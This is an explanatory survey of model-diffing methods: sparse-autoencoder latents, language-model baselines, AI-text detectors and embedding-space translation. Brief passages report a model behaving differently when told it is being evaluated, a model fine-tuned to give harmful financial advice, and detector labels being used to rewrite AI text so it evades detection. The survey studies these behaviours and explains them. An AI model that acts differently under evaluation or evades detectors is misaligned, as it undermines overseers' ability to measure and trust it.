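An analyst who wants a list of suspected changes can use an existing SAE instead of training one. Jiang and colleagues (December 2025; ICML 2026) used one to describe text from many sources. Goodfire had trained it on the hidden states of Llama 3.3 70B, using a large collection of chatbot conversations. The team tried using it to find differences between sets of texts, find properties that occur together, group texts, and search for texts with a given property.

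### One labelled vector per answer

To describe an answer, Jiang and colleagues run Llama over it as a reader model and apply the SAE to each token's hidden state at layer 50. For each of the 65,536 latents, they keep the highest value that any token reaches:

vᵢ = maxₜ h(t, i)

Here h(t, i) is the value of latent i for token t. The result is one vector for the whole answer.

Taking each latent's maximum activation across the tokens of an answer keeps a single medical disclaimer visible in a long answer, where an average would dilute it. But longer answers give every latent more chances to activate. A latent that activates by accident on one token in 1,000 would appear in about 7% of 74-token answers and 52% of 740-token answers. If the new version of a model writes longer answers, many latents will seem more common than before.

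A language model wrote the labels, but only 61,521 of the latents have one. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the other labels may be missing because Goodfire removed many harmful features, which could be the ones a safety researcher most wants to find. Goodfire's service also accepts at most 2,048 tokens, so the team studied only texts shorter than that.

### Differences between two or more models

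To compare two sets of answers, Jiang and colleagues calculate the share of answers in each set that activate a latent, then subtract one share from the other. When they compare one model with several others, they subtract the highest share among the others. If a latent is active in 60% of one model's answers and the highest share among the other models is 35%, the difference is 25 percentage points.

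They take up to 200 latents with the largest differences above 3 points and have a language model relabel them using the answers under study. The language model then summarises the labels into at most ten hypotheses, such as "This response asks for more context". Finally, a language model judge checks every answer against each hypothesis. The percentages they report therefore come from the judge, and the SAE is used only to find candidate differences.

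As a test with known answers, the team had GPT-4o rewrite 500 chatbot responses in 13 tones and checked whether the top latents matched each tone. It did the same for film descriptions of different genres. On a scale from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (same meaning), the latents scored 0.80 for tones and 0.75 for genres. GPT-5 scored 0.78 and 0.90 when shown both sets of texts and asked for the main difference, so the SAE had no overall advantage on these simple differences.

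The main experiment used answers to 1,000 chat prompts from ten models, all from 2025. These are some of the differences that the judge confirmed:

| Model | What it does more often | Lead over the next model |
|---|---|---|
| Grok-4 | Offers further help | 46.3 points |
| Grok-4 | Asks for context to clarify the request | 45.6 points |
| Grok-4 | Admits that it may have misunderstood | 19.3 points |
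| GPT-OSS-120B | Presents information in tables | 38.1 points |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Produces corrupted characters | 35.4 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Opens with a phrase such as "Of course!" | 50.9 points |

One prompt was a riddle about eggs in a carton, but its final question was how many had left the basket. Grok-4 pointed out that there was no earlier mention of a basket, answered the riddle under several interpretations and invited the user to clarify.

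The team compared the SAE with two methods that use only a language model. In both, the model lists the differences between answers to the same prompt. One method then summarises the lists, and the other clusters them. The clustering method also found Grok-4's offers of further help (46.1 points) and GPT-OSS-120B's tables (34.6 points), so finding the largest differences did not require an SAE. On average, the SAE's hypotheses described larger differences. More of them also passed the judge's check when many models were involved, but the pass rates were similar with only two sets of answers.

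The SAE also used fewer tokens, counted here in millions:

| Comparison | SAE | Language model, summaries | Language model, clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three models, each against nine others | 3.5 | 25.3 | 27.5 |
| A fine-tuned model against its base model | 0.7 | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| One model with and without an added instruction | 7.4 | 15.4 | 13.3 |

The claim that language-model methods cost two to eight times as much is based on these totals. They count Llama tokens and Gemini 2.5 Flash tokens equally, though Gemini did most of the other work, so the ratio of actual prices could differ. The saving is greatest when comparing many models, because the SAE vectors can be reused. An analyst comparing two versions once would save only about half.

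In the comparison with an added instruction, the team told Gemini 2.5 Flash that it was being evaluated and gave it 2,000 programming problems. Its answers began by stating the problem's objective 23.4 points more often than without the instruction. When the instruction instead said that the model was being deployed, similar habits, such as breaking the problem into steps, also rose by up to 18 points. Much of the change may therefore come from adding any instruction, rather than from telling the model it was being evaluated.

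### A stronger baseline

*Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* repeated the comparison with an improved language-model method and a modified version of the SAE method. It tested the resulting hypotheses on 500 new prompts, measuring frequency and accuracy. Frequency is the share of prompts on which the judge finds the property in either model's answer, and accuracy is the share of those prompts on which the predicted model is the one that shows it. One hypothesis was that a model trained on risky financial advice gives harmful advice. The judge found this behaviour on only 17 of the 500 prompts, a frequency of 3.4%, but always in the predicted model, an accuracy of 100%.

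The two methods were about equal on both measures, but they described differences at different levels. For a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, the language-model method reported an increase in tables, while the SAE method reported an increase in the pipe and hyphen characters that draw them. A count with ordinary code confirmed that the share of answers containing tables had risen from 0.7% to 13.9%. Only the language-model method detected that the model trained on financial advice wrote shorter answers, averaging 68 tokens instead of 496. An analyst who uses an SAE should therefore measure length separately.

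Neither method detected that researchers had trained another model to assume its user was a woman. The assumption rarely showed in the answers to these prompts, so no analysis of the text could have found it reliably.

### Properties that occur together

Latents can also show which properties of texts go together. Jiang and colleagues measure this with normalised pointwise mutual information:

NPMI(i, j) = log [ P(i, j) / (P(i) P(j)) ] / [ −log P(i, j) ]

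P(i) is the share of texts in which latent i is active, and P(i, j) is the share in which both i and j are. The score is 0 if the latents are independent and 1 if they always occur together. Suppose each latent is active in 1% of texts and both are active in 0.8%. If they were independent, both would be active in only 0.01% of texts, so they occur together 80 times as often as expected, and the score is log 80 / −log 0.008 ≈ 0.91.

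The SAE has about 2.1 billion pairs of latents, and most high-scoring pairs are uninteresting, such as "dog" and "pet". The team therefore looks for high-scoring pairs whose labels have dissimilar embeddings. It also discards pairs that activate on the same token, because these may be a single property with two labels.

To test the method, the team added ten Croatian texts full of emojis to 990 ordinary documents. The SAE method found the link between Croatian and emojis. A language model asked for surprising correlations found it in only one of ten such batches, although it found a link between baseball and slang in all ten. The SAE method also worked when only ten of 10,000 texts had the planted combination. However, the team used keywords to recognise the relevant pairs, and an analyst who doesn't know what to look for would have to read through the candidates.

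The method's most convincing result came from the training data of Tulu-3, an open model built from Llama-3.1-8B. In 10,000 prompts and their model answers, latents for mathematics, lists and mathematical notation in the prompt correlated with latents for "hope" in the answer. The team read these examples and found that many answers to mathematics problems contained the sentence "I hope it is correct". The language-model baseline had proposed 100 correlations in the same data, but this was not among them.

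The team then tested whether Tulu-3 had learned the habit by writing new prompts that varied five features, including whether a problem had several parts and whether it involved a character. Tulu-3 used the phrase when a problem had both of these features, and sometimes in programming questions too. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has the same base model but different training, never used it. The phrase came from a formatting instruction given to the model that generated the training data. The habit is harmless, but the team used a pattern in the training data to predict behaviour on new prompts and tested the prediction with another model for comparison, which gives much stronger evidence than a correlation alone.

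In a second case study, Jiang and colleagues compared five OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5-turbo to GPT-5, and kept the latents that became more frequent with every generation. The judge confirmed a trend towards nuanced explanations that acknowledge trade-offs or criticisms. From GPT-4.1 onwards, the models also offered further help specific to the user's question. The team then searched for pairs of prompt and answer properties that increasingly occurred together. They chose one of about 70 pairs to test, largely out of interest. It suggested that newer models personify objects more when they play a character. On 185 new role-play prompts, personification increased across the generations, and GPT-5 personified objects almost every time.

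### Why mathematics answers fall into topics

Jiang and colleagues grouped 1,000 solutions to school mathematics problems in three ways. They used ordinary embeddings from OpenAI, embeddings from INSTRUCTOR with an instruction to group by reasoning style, and the 500 SAE latents whose labels were closest to "step by step reasoning". To check the groups, they had a language model assign each solution to a group using only the groups' descriptions. Random guessing would put about a third of the solutions back in their own group.

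| Representation | Groups, with the share of solutions put back correctly |
|---|---|
| OpenAI embeddings | Time and speed (42%), money (94%), counting objects (98%) |
| INSTRUCTOR | Time (52%), money (98%), counting objects (88%) |
| Selected SAE latents | "First" and "then" (75%), "so" and "since" (55%), direct calculation (73%) |

Ordinary embeddings grouped the solutions by topic because contrastive training usually pairs texts on the same subject. Two solutions about shopping share a subject and many words, while words that mark reasoning style, such as "first" and "then", are only a few of the tokens. INSTRUCTOR also grouped them by topic despite its instruction, probably because few of its training pairs concern reasoning style.

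The SAE lets the team remove latents about topic before calculating similarity. It treats each latent as active or inactive and uses Jaccard similarity, which is the number of latents active in both texts divided by the number active in at least one. Suppose solutions A and B activate the same four latents about shopping, while C activates four about travel. A and C also activate a latent for "first" and "then", and B activates one for "so" and "since". Removing the shopping and travel latents raises the similarity of A and C from 1/9 to 1 and lowers that of A and B from 4/6 to 0.

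| Latents used | Similarity of A and B | Similarity of A and C |
|---|---|---|
| All | 4/6 ≈ 0.67 | 1/9 ≈ 0.11 |
| Style only | 0 | 1 |

The choice of latents changes which solutions are grouped together. In the ordinary embedding space, the style groups were only 2.4 to 4.3 standard deviations more tightly connected than random groups of solutions, compared with 16 to 46 for the topic groups.

Neither the SAE nor the ordinary embeddings reproduced the sentiment or emotion labels that people had given to social media posts. Jaccard similarity gives every latent equal weight, so an SAE with many latents for kinds of sadness and few for surprise could separate kinds of sadness more readily than it separates sadness from surprise.

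### Text about loops and text stuck in a loop

Jiang and colleagues searched for answers in which a model got stuck repeating itself. With OpenAI's embeddings, the top result was a passage about a model whose context memory was being corrupted. The SAE's top result was a French passage that repeated "de la peur" ("of fear") over and over.

An embedding model compares the query with each text's overall content, so the nearest neighbours of this query are texts about models and repetition. The French passage is about fear and has little in common with the query. With the SAE, the team instead compares the query with the latents' labels, finds a latent for a model stuck in a repetitive loop, and ranks the texts by how strongly they activate that latent, so a text can rank highly without resembling the query.

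To help the ordinary embeddings, the team also had a language model write example phrases for each query, such as "The sky is blue" repeated several times. The top result was then "Grass is green", which matches the example's subject but not its repetition.

The full test used six collections of 10,000 texts, with 30 to 50 queries per collection, and measured performance by mean average precision. For each correct text in a query's ranking, this measure calculates the share of results up to and including that text that are correct. The average of these shares is the query's score, and the mean over all queries is the final score. For example, if a query has two correct texts, ranked first and fourth, its score is (1/1 + 2/4) / 2 = 0.75.

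| Collection | OpenAI with example phrases | SAE | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot prompts | 0.412 | 0.361 | 0.470 |
| Chatbot answers | 0.373 | 0.418 | 0.476 |
| Reasoning traces | 0.333 | 0.409 | 0.396 |
| Web pages and other documents | 0.446 | 0.443 | 0.530 |
| Biology abstracts | 0.524 | 0.529 | 0.585 |
| Short stories | 0.406 | 0.468 | 0.496 |

The combination scored highest on every collection except reasoning traces, which suggests that the two methods find different texts. The SAE raised the score from 0.13 to 0.53 for the query about loops but lowered it from 0.66 to 0.43 for brief answers. The label of the best-matching latent for brief answers described instructions that ask for brevity rather than brief answers, so the confusion between having a property and mentioning it can occur in an SAE's labels too.

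### Limits of the reader model

Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that their method shares the weaknesses of SAEs, including absorption, and can find only properties for which the SAE has latents. Its vectors are not designed to measure similarity. The researchers also consider their ways of combining and comparing latents provisional.

The choice of SAE made a large difference. With Gemma 2 2B as the reader model, an SAE with about 16,000 latents recovered none of the planted correlations. None of its latents had "Croatian" or "Slavic" in the label. An SAE with about 65,000 latents for the same model recovered some of the correlations, along with much more noise. A larger reader model helped only on some texts. Latents from the 70-billion-parameter Llama matched their labels better than those from an 8-billion-parameter version on GPT-5's answers, but not on biology abstracts or general documents.

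The results also depend heavily on Gemini 2.5 Flash, which wrote many of the labels and judged most of the hypotheses. If it makes the same mistake about a property in both roles, the check won't reveal it. An analyst should read a sample of the judge's decisions.

### Hypotheses from ordinary embeddings

HypotheSAEs, a method that Movva and colleagues published in 2025, does a similar job without a large reader model. As *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) describes it, the method trains an SAE on ordinary text embeddings, selects the latents that best predict an outcome, and has a language model describe what each one responds to. For the selection it can use LASSO, a regression that minimises

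Σₙ (yₙ − β₀ − Σᵢ βᵢvₙᵢ)² + λ Σᵢ |βᵢ|

Here yₙ is the outcome for text n, vₙᵢ is the value of latent i in that text, and the βs are weights. The last term penalises large weights and sets most of them to exactly zero. A larger λ leaves fewer latents with nonzero weights.

Movva and colleagues found, for example, that headlines mentioning surprise or shock attracted more engagement, and that restaurant reviews mentioning food safety had lower ratings. According to *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025), their method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than topic models, counts of short phrases or prompting a language model, and people rated its hypotheses as more helpful.

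To compare two versions of a model, the analyst can set y to 1 for new answers and 0 for old ones. But if the new answers are longer, LASSO may select latents that merely reflect length. The 2026 extension lets the analyst include length as a covariate, so the selection favours latents that predict the version even among answers of similar length.

### Recognising which model wrote a text

The same kind of data can train a classifier to identify the model that wrote an answer. *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that fine-tuned embedding models do this with very high accuracy. Shuffling the words in each answer reduced accuracy only slightly, so much of the information must be in word choice rather than word order. For models trained to follow instructions, even the first few tokens of an answer helped identify the model. *Asymmetric Idiosyncrasies in Multimodal Models*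 (2026) cites other studies in which the source remained recognisable after paraphrasing or translation.

High accuracy on such a test shows that two sets of answers differ, but the difference may be trivial. If the new version of the analyst's model began every answer with "Certainly", a classifier could separate the versions perfectly, so she also needs to know which properties the classifier uses.

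Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026), in *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, addressed this problem for detectors that distinguish AI text from human text. They used SAEs for four layers of Gemma 2 2B, kept each latent's highest activation in a text, and had a language model label each latent. They then tested whether a language model given only the label could predict how strongly the latent would activate on 50 texts. The final detector used only latents whose predicted and actual activations had a correlation of at least 0.7. It was a logistic regression with a LASSO penalty, so each decision is based on a sum of labelled contributions.

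The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of flagged texts that really are AI-written with the share of AI-written texts that the detector flags. The scores run from 0 to 100:

| Detector | Familiar data | New data (COLING) | New data (RAID) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma fine-tuned as a detector | 98.0 | 75.2 | 89.3 |
| Over 930 grammatical and stylistic features | 77.9 | 72.0 | 73.5 |
| SAE latents of the fine-tuned detector | 96.8 | 75.4 | 93.2 |
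| SAE latents of ordinary Gemma, adapted to these texts | 91.0 | 92.2 | 91.7 |

The labelled latents of ordinary Gemma did best on one new collection and nearly best on the other. Dugan and colleagues suggest that Gemma had learned features of AI text before anyone trained it to detect such text.

On academic peer reviews, every detector Dugan and colleagues trained was almost perfect, so they suspected the task was too easy. The labels showed why the reviews were easy to tell apart. A latent for colons after bold headings was active in 54,293 reviews by GPT-4o and 11 by people. The word "thorough" was a sign of Llama, while "seem" and "seems", used to express an opinion, were signs of a human reviewer. Some of these differences reflect how the models really write, but a detector that relies on bold headings could fail on reviews in plain text. Dugan and colleagues let the person auditing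 the detector decide which features are acceptable.

They also tested whether the labels describe what the detectors respond to. Asking Gemini to make AI-written texts sound more human changed at most 8.7% of the verdicts. Giving it the list of active features, and updating the list over three rounds, changed 60% to 100%. The labels are therefore informative, but people can also use them to evade detection. In an informal check, about half of the labels were almost exactly right and the others were too broad to varying degrees.

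### How many answers are enough

Suppose 10% of the old version's answers ask a clarifying question and 30% of the new version's do. To detect a difference between two rates p₁ and p₂, the analyst needs about n answers from each version, where

n = [ z₁√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + z₂√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) ]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p̄ is the average of the two rates. For a two-sided test with a 5% chance of a false alarm, z₁ is 1.96. For 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real, z₂ is 0.84. In the example,

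n = (1.96 × 0.566 + 0.84 × 0.548)² / 0.04 ≈ 61.6

so she needs 62 answers per version. Small differences need far more, and so does testing every latent:

| Rates | One planned test | One of 65,536 tests |
|---|---|---|
| 10% and 30% | 62 | 266 |
| 30% and 33% | 3,763 | about 16,050 |
| 0.5% and 1% | 4,673 | about 19,900 |

The last column uses the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% significance level by the number of tests and so raises z₁ from 1.96 to 4.94. Without a correction, testing 65,536 latents would give about 65,536 × 0.05 ≈ 3,277 false alarms even if the versions behaved identically. Looking for trends can also produce false alarms. If nothing changed across five generations of models, a latent's five frequencies would still be in rising order 1 time in 120, or for about 546 latents.

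The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict. It sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most 0.05k/m. If k is 200, which requires the 200th p-value to be about 0.00015 or less, the analyst can report all 200 latents and expect at most about ten to be false alarms.

The formula for n treats the two sets of answers as independent. When both versions answer the same prompts, as here, McNemar's test is usually more sensitive. It uses only the prompts on which the versions differ. Suppose hedging rises from 3,000 to 3,300 of 10,000 answers because 900 answers gain a hedge and 600 lose one. Treating the answers as independent puts the increase 4.6 standard errors from zero. McNemar's test gives (900 − 600) / √1,500 ≈ 7.7.

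### Discovery on one half, confirmation on the other

*Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) pairs a large set of SAE concepts with statistical tests designed for many hypotheses. Since the SAE learned its latents from other texts, they amount to hypotheses that existed before anyone saw the new data. This no longer holds once a language model relabels the latents using the analyst's own answers, because the wording then fits those answers. She can avoid the problem by dividing her 10,000 prompts:

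1. Split the prompts at random into two halves of 5,000, keeping both versions' answers to each prompt together.
2. Compare all the latents on the discovery half, read the answers, and write down about five hypotheses.
3. Fix the wording of each hypothesis and the instructions to the judge.
4. Run the judge on the confirmation half without revealing which version wrote which answer.
5. Test each hypothesis at 1%, which is 5% divided by five, and report the differences from this half only.

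Differences on the discovery half are usually too large, because she chose them for being large. If every latent were active in 10% of both versions' answers, the largest of 65,536 chance differences would typically be about 2.6 points. Splitting the answers also makes real differences harder to confirm. With 5,000 answers per version, she would have only about a 74% chance of confirming a rise from 30% to 33%, even without allowing for the judge's mistakes.

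Jiang and colleagues mostly ran their judge on the same answers that had suggested the hypotheses. This can reveal a wrong label, but not a difference that arose by chance. Grok-4's lead of 45.6 points in asking for context is very unlikely to be due to chance, since it is about 20 standard errors with 1,000 answers per model. But they accepted any difference above 1 point, and for a property found in 10% of answers, the standard error of the difference is about 1.3 points.

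*Beyond Job Titles* (2026), a study of job advertisements, checked eight SAE labels on held-out texts and confirmed five. A separate check also confirmed five of eight. If the analyst's hypotheses held up at the same rate, about two of her five would fail.

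## How far separately trained models arrange texts alike

A difference in embeddings that holds up on held-out prompts shows that two sets of answers differ. An analyst may also hope to use the embeddings to learn about the model that wrote the answers. If separately trained networks arrange texts in much the same way, answers that lie close together in an embedding space should also have similar hidden states in that model, even if the analyst can't see those states.

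### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the best-known version of this idea, the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. According to the hypothesis, neural networks converge on a common representation of the world as they grow, even when one learns from text and another from images. The name refers to Plato's view that the objects we perceive are shadows of ideal forms. In the hypothesis, a photograph and its caption are shadows of the same scene.

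*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) lists three proposed reasons for convergence: training data, training objectives and scale. Developers train most language models on large, overlapping collections of web text. A network that predicts the next word and a network that matches questions with answers both benefit from representing the same facts. Larger networks can represent more of the structure in their data, so they may depend less on shortcuts that differ between networks.

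*Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) conjectures a stronger version for text, in which networks trained with the same objective on the same kind of data become so alike that a computer can learn to translate between their spaces without any text that both have embedded. An embedding model and a generating model usually have different training objectives, so even strong evidence for the conjecture would not settle the analyst's question.

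### Measuring whether two spaces are alike

A measure of similarity between spaces shouldn't depend on their axes, which are largely arbitrary. Centered kernel alignment (CKA) compares how two models arrange the same n texts. Let A and B be tables of embeddings with one row per text, after centring each space. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Ventriloquist LLMs*, use the linear version:

CKA(A, B) = ‖AᵀB‖² / (‖AᵀA‖ ‖BᵀB‖)

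Here ‖M‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of M. The score runs from 0 to 1. We can get the same score by listing the dot products between all pairs of texts in each space and taking the cosine similarity of the two lists. Rotating a space leaves its dot products unchanged, and doubling every embedding multiplies them all by four, which doesn't affect the cosine. Rotation and uniform scaling therefore don't change CKA, but stretching a single axis does.

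Suppose space A represents both topic and hedging, while space B represents only topic:

| Answer | Space A | Space B |
|---|---|---|
| Medical, hedged | (1, 1) | 1 |
| Medical, plain | (1, −1) | 1 |
| Tax, hedged | (−1, 1) | −1 |
| Tax, plain | (−1, −1) | −1 |

AᵀB is (4, 0), so the numerator is 16. AᵀA has 4 in both diagonal positions and zeros elsewhere, so its norm is √32 ≈ 5.66, and BᵀB is 4. The score is 16 / (5.66 × 4) ≈ 0.71.

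Nearest-neighbour overlap considers only which texts are close to each other. If N_A(i) and N_B(i) are the k nearest neighbours of text i in the two spaces, the score is

overlap = (1/n) Σ |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)| / k

where the vertical bars count the texts in both sets. If three of a text's ten nearest neighbours are the same in both spaces, that text contributes 0.3.

Relative representations, which Moschella and colleagues proposed in 2022, replace a text's coordinates with its similarities to a fixed set of anchor texts:

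r(x) = [cos(x, a₁), cos(x, a₂), …, cos(x, a_m)]

In *mini-vec2vec*, Dar (2025) compares the anchors to landmarks on a map. With anchors at (1, 0) and (0, 1), a text at (0.6, 0.8) has similarities of 0.6 and 0.8 to them, which make up its relative representation. If a second model's space is a rotation of the first, the text and anchors have different coordinates, but the similarities are still 0.6 and 0.8. An analyst can therefore compare two models with different numbers of coordinates if she embeds the same anchors with both.

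### Translating without paired texts

If two models have embedded the same texts, ordinary regression can find a map from one space to the other. Jha and colleagues' method, vec2vec, addresses the harder case in which the texts differ. It takes a million passages embedded by one model and a million different passages embedded by another, and has to find the translation between the two spaces from how the points are arranged in each.

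For each embedding model, vec2vec trains an input adapter that converts embeddings into a shared space and an output adapter that converts them back. A network T between the adapters is common to both models. If A₁ is the input adapter for the first model and B₂ the output adapter for the second, the translation is

F₁(x) = B₂(T(A₁(x)))

F₂ translates in the other direction. The training loss has four parts:

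- **Adversarial loss.** A separate network, the discriminator, learns to tell translated embeddings from real ones, and training adjusts the translator to make this as hard as possible. Further discriminators do the same in the shared space.
- **Reconstruction loss.** Converting an embedding into the shared space and back into its own space should return the original, so the loss includes |B₁(T(A₁(x))) − x|².
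- **Cycle loss.** Translating an embedding to the other space and back should also return the original, so the loss includes |F₂(F₁(x)) − x|².
- **Preservation loss.** Translations that change the pattern of dot products between texts increase the loss.

The adversarial loss alone wouldn't be enough, because a translator could swap the regions for texts about law and cooking and still produce a realistic cloud. The cycle loss would not reveal the swap, because the return translation could reverse it. The dot products could reveal it, since texts about law should be closer to texts about politics than texts about cooking are. In a test with one pair of models, removing any one of the preservation loss, the cycle loss or the discriminators in the shared space reduced accuracy from 91% to zero.

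Jha and colleagues translated embeddings between five text models: GTR, which builds on the language model T5; Granite, which builds on RoBERTa; and E5, GTE and Stella, which all build on BERT. Accuracy here is the share of translated embeddings whose nearest real embedding, out of 8,192, belongs to the same text. It was between 82% and 100% for every translation. They also translated between GTE and a much larger Qwen model, with accuracies of 92% and 88% when choosing among 1,024 texts.

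The method failed in several cases. Translations to and from CLIP, which learned from images and captions, were between 0% and 72% accurate. Training was unstable. For models with different base networks, only three of fifteen runs reached 80% accuracy in a fixed amount of training. The main results come from the best of several runs. With 10,000 embeddings from one model instead of a million, accuracy was only 1%, but with 50,000 it was 81%.

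The most revealing failure was on medical records. Jha and colleagues had trained the translators on search questions and Wikipedia passages. When they translated GTR embeddings of medical records into E5's space, the results averaged a cosine similarity of 0.82 with the correct embeddings. Yet only 1% were closest to the right record, which ranked about 1,414th out of 8,192 on average. The translated embeddings were in the right region for medical records but had lost most of what distinguishes one record from another. An analyst translating embeddings of answers that all concern similar subjects could have the same problem.

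### A rotation is nearly enough

Dar showed that a much simpler method works at least as well for most pairs of the five text models. His mini-vec2vec looks for a rotation in six steps:

1. Centre each space and scale every embedding to length 1.
2. Divide each space into 20 clusters and compute the cosine similarities between the cluster centres.
3. Match the clusters in one space with those in the other so that the two tables of similarities fit as closely as possible.
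4. Use the matched centres as anchors and compute every text's relative representation. Repeat steps 2 and 3 thirty times and join the results, so that a few bad matches do little harm.
5. Pair each text with the average of the 50 texts in the other space that have the most similar relative representations. Find the rotation that best fits these approximate pairs.
6. Apply the rotation, find new neighbours, fit the rotation again and repeat.

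If S^A and S^B are the tables from step 2, step 3 looks for the reordering π of the clusters that maximises

Σᵢ Σⱼ S^A(i, j) S^B(π(i), π(j))

The refinement averages successive rotations, so the final map is linear but only approximately a rotation. A run uses about 52,000 embeddings, half from each model, and takes less than ten minutes on an ordinary processor, while a vec2vec run takes one to seven days on a graphics processor. The method rarely failed, and only between GTR and GTE, where accuracy sometimes fell to about 90%.

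This table shows the accuracy of both methods, along with the result of comparing the raw coordinates without any translation:

| Translation | Base networks | No translation | vec2vec | mini-vec2vec |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTE to Stella | BERT, BERT | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| E5 to GTE | BERT, BERT | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Granite to GTR | RoBERTa, T5 | 0% | 99% | 99% |
| GTE to GTR | BERT, T5 | 0% | 91% | 98% |
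| E5 to GTR | BERT, T5 | 0% | 82% | 96% |

The three models built on BERT needed no translation, probably because contrastive training left much of BERT's arrangement of axes in place. Agreement between models built on the same base network is therefore weak evidence that separately trained networks converge. The results for models built on different base networks are better evidence, although those models were still trained with similar objectives on similar kinds of text.

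Texts can be matched correctly even when the two spaces are not nearly identical. After Dar subtracted each space's average embedding, the mean cosine similarity between a translated embedding and the correct one was only 0.49 to 0.71. At a cosine of 0.5, the translated vector accounts for a quarter of the correct one's squared length, since 0.5² = 0.25. That can be enough to identify a text, because random vectors with 768 coordinates typically have cosines within about 0.04 of zero. The remaining three quarters could include, for example, differences in how the two models represent hedging.

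### Comparisons between language models

Gorbett and Jana measured CKA between five embedding models from different developers, including OpenAI, Cohere and Google, and found scores from 0.595 to 0.881. They also compared language models, representing each text by the average of a model's final hidden states over its tokens. Many of those pairs scored above 0.5, but the scores varied more than those for embedding models.

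Gorbett and Jana then tested whether a classifier trained on one model's embeddings would work on another's. They fitted a linear map from the source model's space to the target's and applied the target's classifier to the mapped embeddings. Accuracy fell by at most one percentage point for news topics, while the largest fall for question types was from 97.0% to 91.2%. An analyst could use the same method to move a hedging direction from one embedding space to another without writing new examples. She should fit the map on texts like her own, because accuracy on question types was only 58% to 66% when Gorbett and Jana fitted it on Wikipedia articles and film reviews.

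In a more demanding test, Gorbett and Jana mapped the final hidden states of Qwen2.5-7B into the space of Llama-3-8B, then used Llama's output head, the last step of the network, to choose the next token. The combination answered 70 of 100 multiple-choice questions correctly, the same as Qwen alone. Mapping Llama's states into Qwen's space gave 58 correct answers, the same as Llama alone. Among 23 pairs of larger models, the quality of the generated text correlated strongly (0.90) with how similarly the two models divide text into tokens.

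With hidden states from a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through the networks, the combinations answered no questions correctly. Gorbett and Jana conclude that the models are compatible only at the output stage, and that this is not evidence of shared reasoning. The successes concern only the output stage, but the failures are weak evidence about the middle layers, because an output head is trained on final hidden states and might fail on its own model's middle layers too.

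### Why training pairs matter

Two theoretical papers from October 2026 try to explain when models become alike. Balestriero and LeCun (2026), in *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, study networks that learn from pairs of related inputs, as embedding models do. They consider a world with a finite number of situations, which one network receives as photographs and another as captions. If the training pairs link the same situations for both networks, and the loss has only one best solution apart from rotations, the networks learn the same embedding up to a rotation. This is because the photograph and the caption serve only as labels for the same situation, so both networks minimise the same loss.

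The theorem assumes perfect training on unlimited data, and that each input fully identifies its situation. A real caption leaves out much of the scene. For one simplified loss, Balestriero and LeCun also prove a limit on how far apart the embeddings can be when the training pairs differ. After the best rotation, the root-mean-square distance between them is at most

(2√2 / δ) ‖K₁ − K₂‖

K₁ and K₂ record how often each network's training pairs link any two situations, adjusted for how common the situations are. The gap δ measures how clearly the directions an embedding keeps stand out from those it leaves out. In 300 simulated worlds, the actual distance never exceeded 18% of this limit, so the limit is loose.

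For an analyst, the theory's most useful implication is that training pairs affect whether a model represents wording. Two people's captions of the same scene share content but not wording, so a network trained on such pairs learns to ignore wording. The beginning and end of one document share both content and style. Balestriero and LeCun treat next-token prediction as training on pairs of this second kind, which rewards a language model for representing style. If the model uses 10 of 100 directions of equal variance for wording, its average squared distance from an embedding learned from images must be at least 20 even after the best rotation, compared with 200 for two unrelated embeddings.

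In one experiment, a text encoder with 109 million parameters was trained on pairs of texts about the same scene and compared with DINOv2, an image model. Its neighbour overlap with DINOv2 was 0.184, higher than the 0.154 for Qwen2.5-72B, a language model about 660 times larger. Similarity therefore depends on more than scale, and an embedding model may arrange texts differently from a generating model because of the pairs used to train it. The differences are likely to involve tone and phrasing, which analysts often want to study.

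Doshi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *A theory of platonic representations in language models*, ask why a sentence and its translation have similar hidden states. They created pairs of artificial languages with the same abstract grammar but different words and surface rules, and trained small transformers on them. Hidden states for translated sentences were most alike in the middle layers, where, according to the theory, models represent the abstract structure. The same pattern appeared when they trained a separate model on each language. If this also holds for natural text, the middle layers of a generating model may be the most likely to resemble an outside embedding.

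Doshi and colleagues also distinguish similarity from alignment. Two spaces are similar if the same texts are neighbours in both, and aligned if they also encode shared information along the same directions. A hedging direction found in one space works in the other without a new map only if the spaces are aligned. A high CKA score doesn't show that they are aligned.

### What a high score can hide

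Return to the four answers about medicine and tax, but suppose that space A places topics at ±10 on its main axis and hedging at ±1 on its second. Hedging then has 1% of the variance of topic. Space B has the same main axis and no information about hedging. The calculation is now

CKA = 400² / (√(400² + 4²) × 400) ≈ 0.99995

A linear probe could identify every hedged answer in space A, but no method could do so in space B. This difference hardly affects CKA, which depends mostly on the directions with the most variance. If the generating model's hidden states were like A and the embeddings were like B, their CKA score would be nearly perfect even though the embeddings could not be used to detect hedging at all.

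Neighbour overlap can be more sensitive to such differences. Suppose each of the four positions holds thousands of answers that vary slightly in topic. All ten nearest neighbours of a hedged answer are hedged in space A, but only about five are in space B, so the overlap is roughly 0.5 while CKA remains close to 1. With only the original four answers, the overlap is perfect, because each answer's nearest neighbour in both spaces is the other answer on the same topic.

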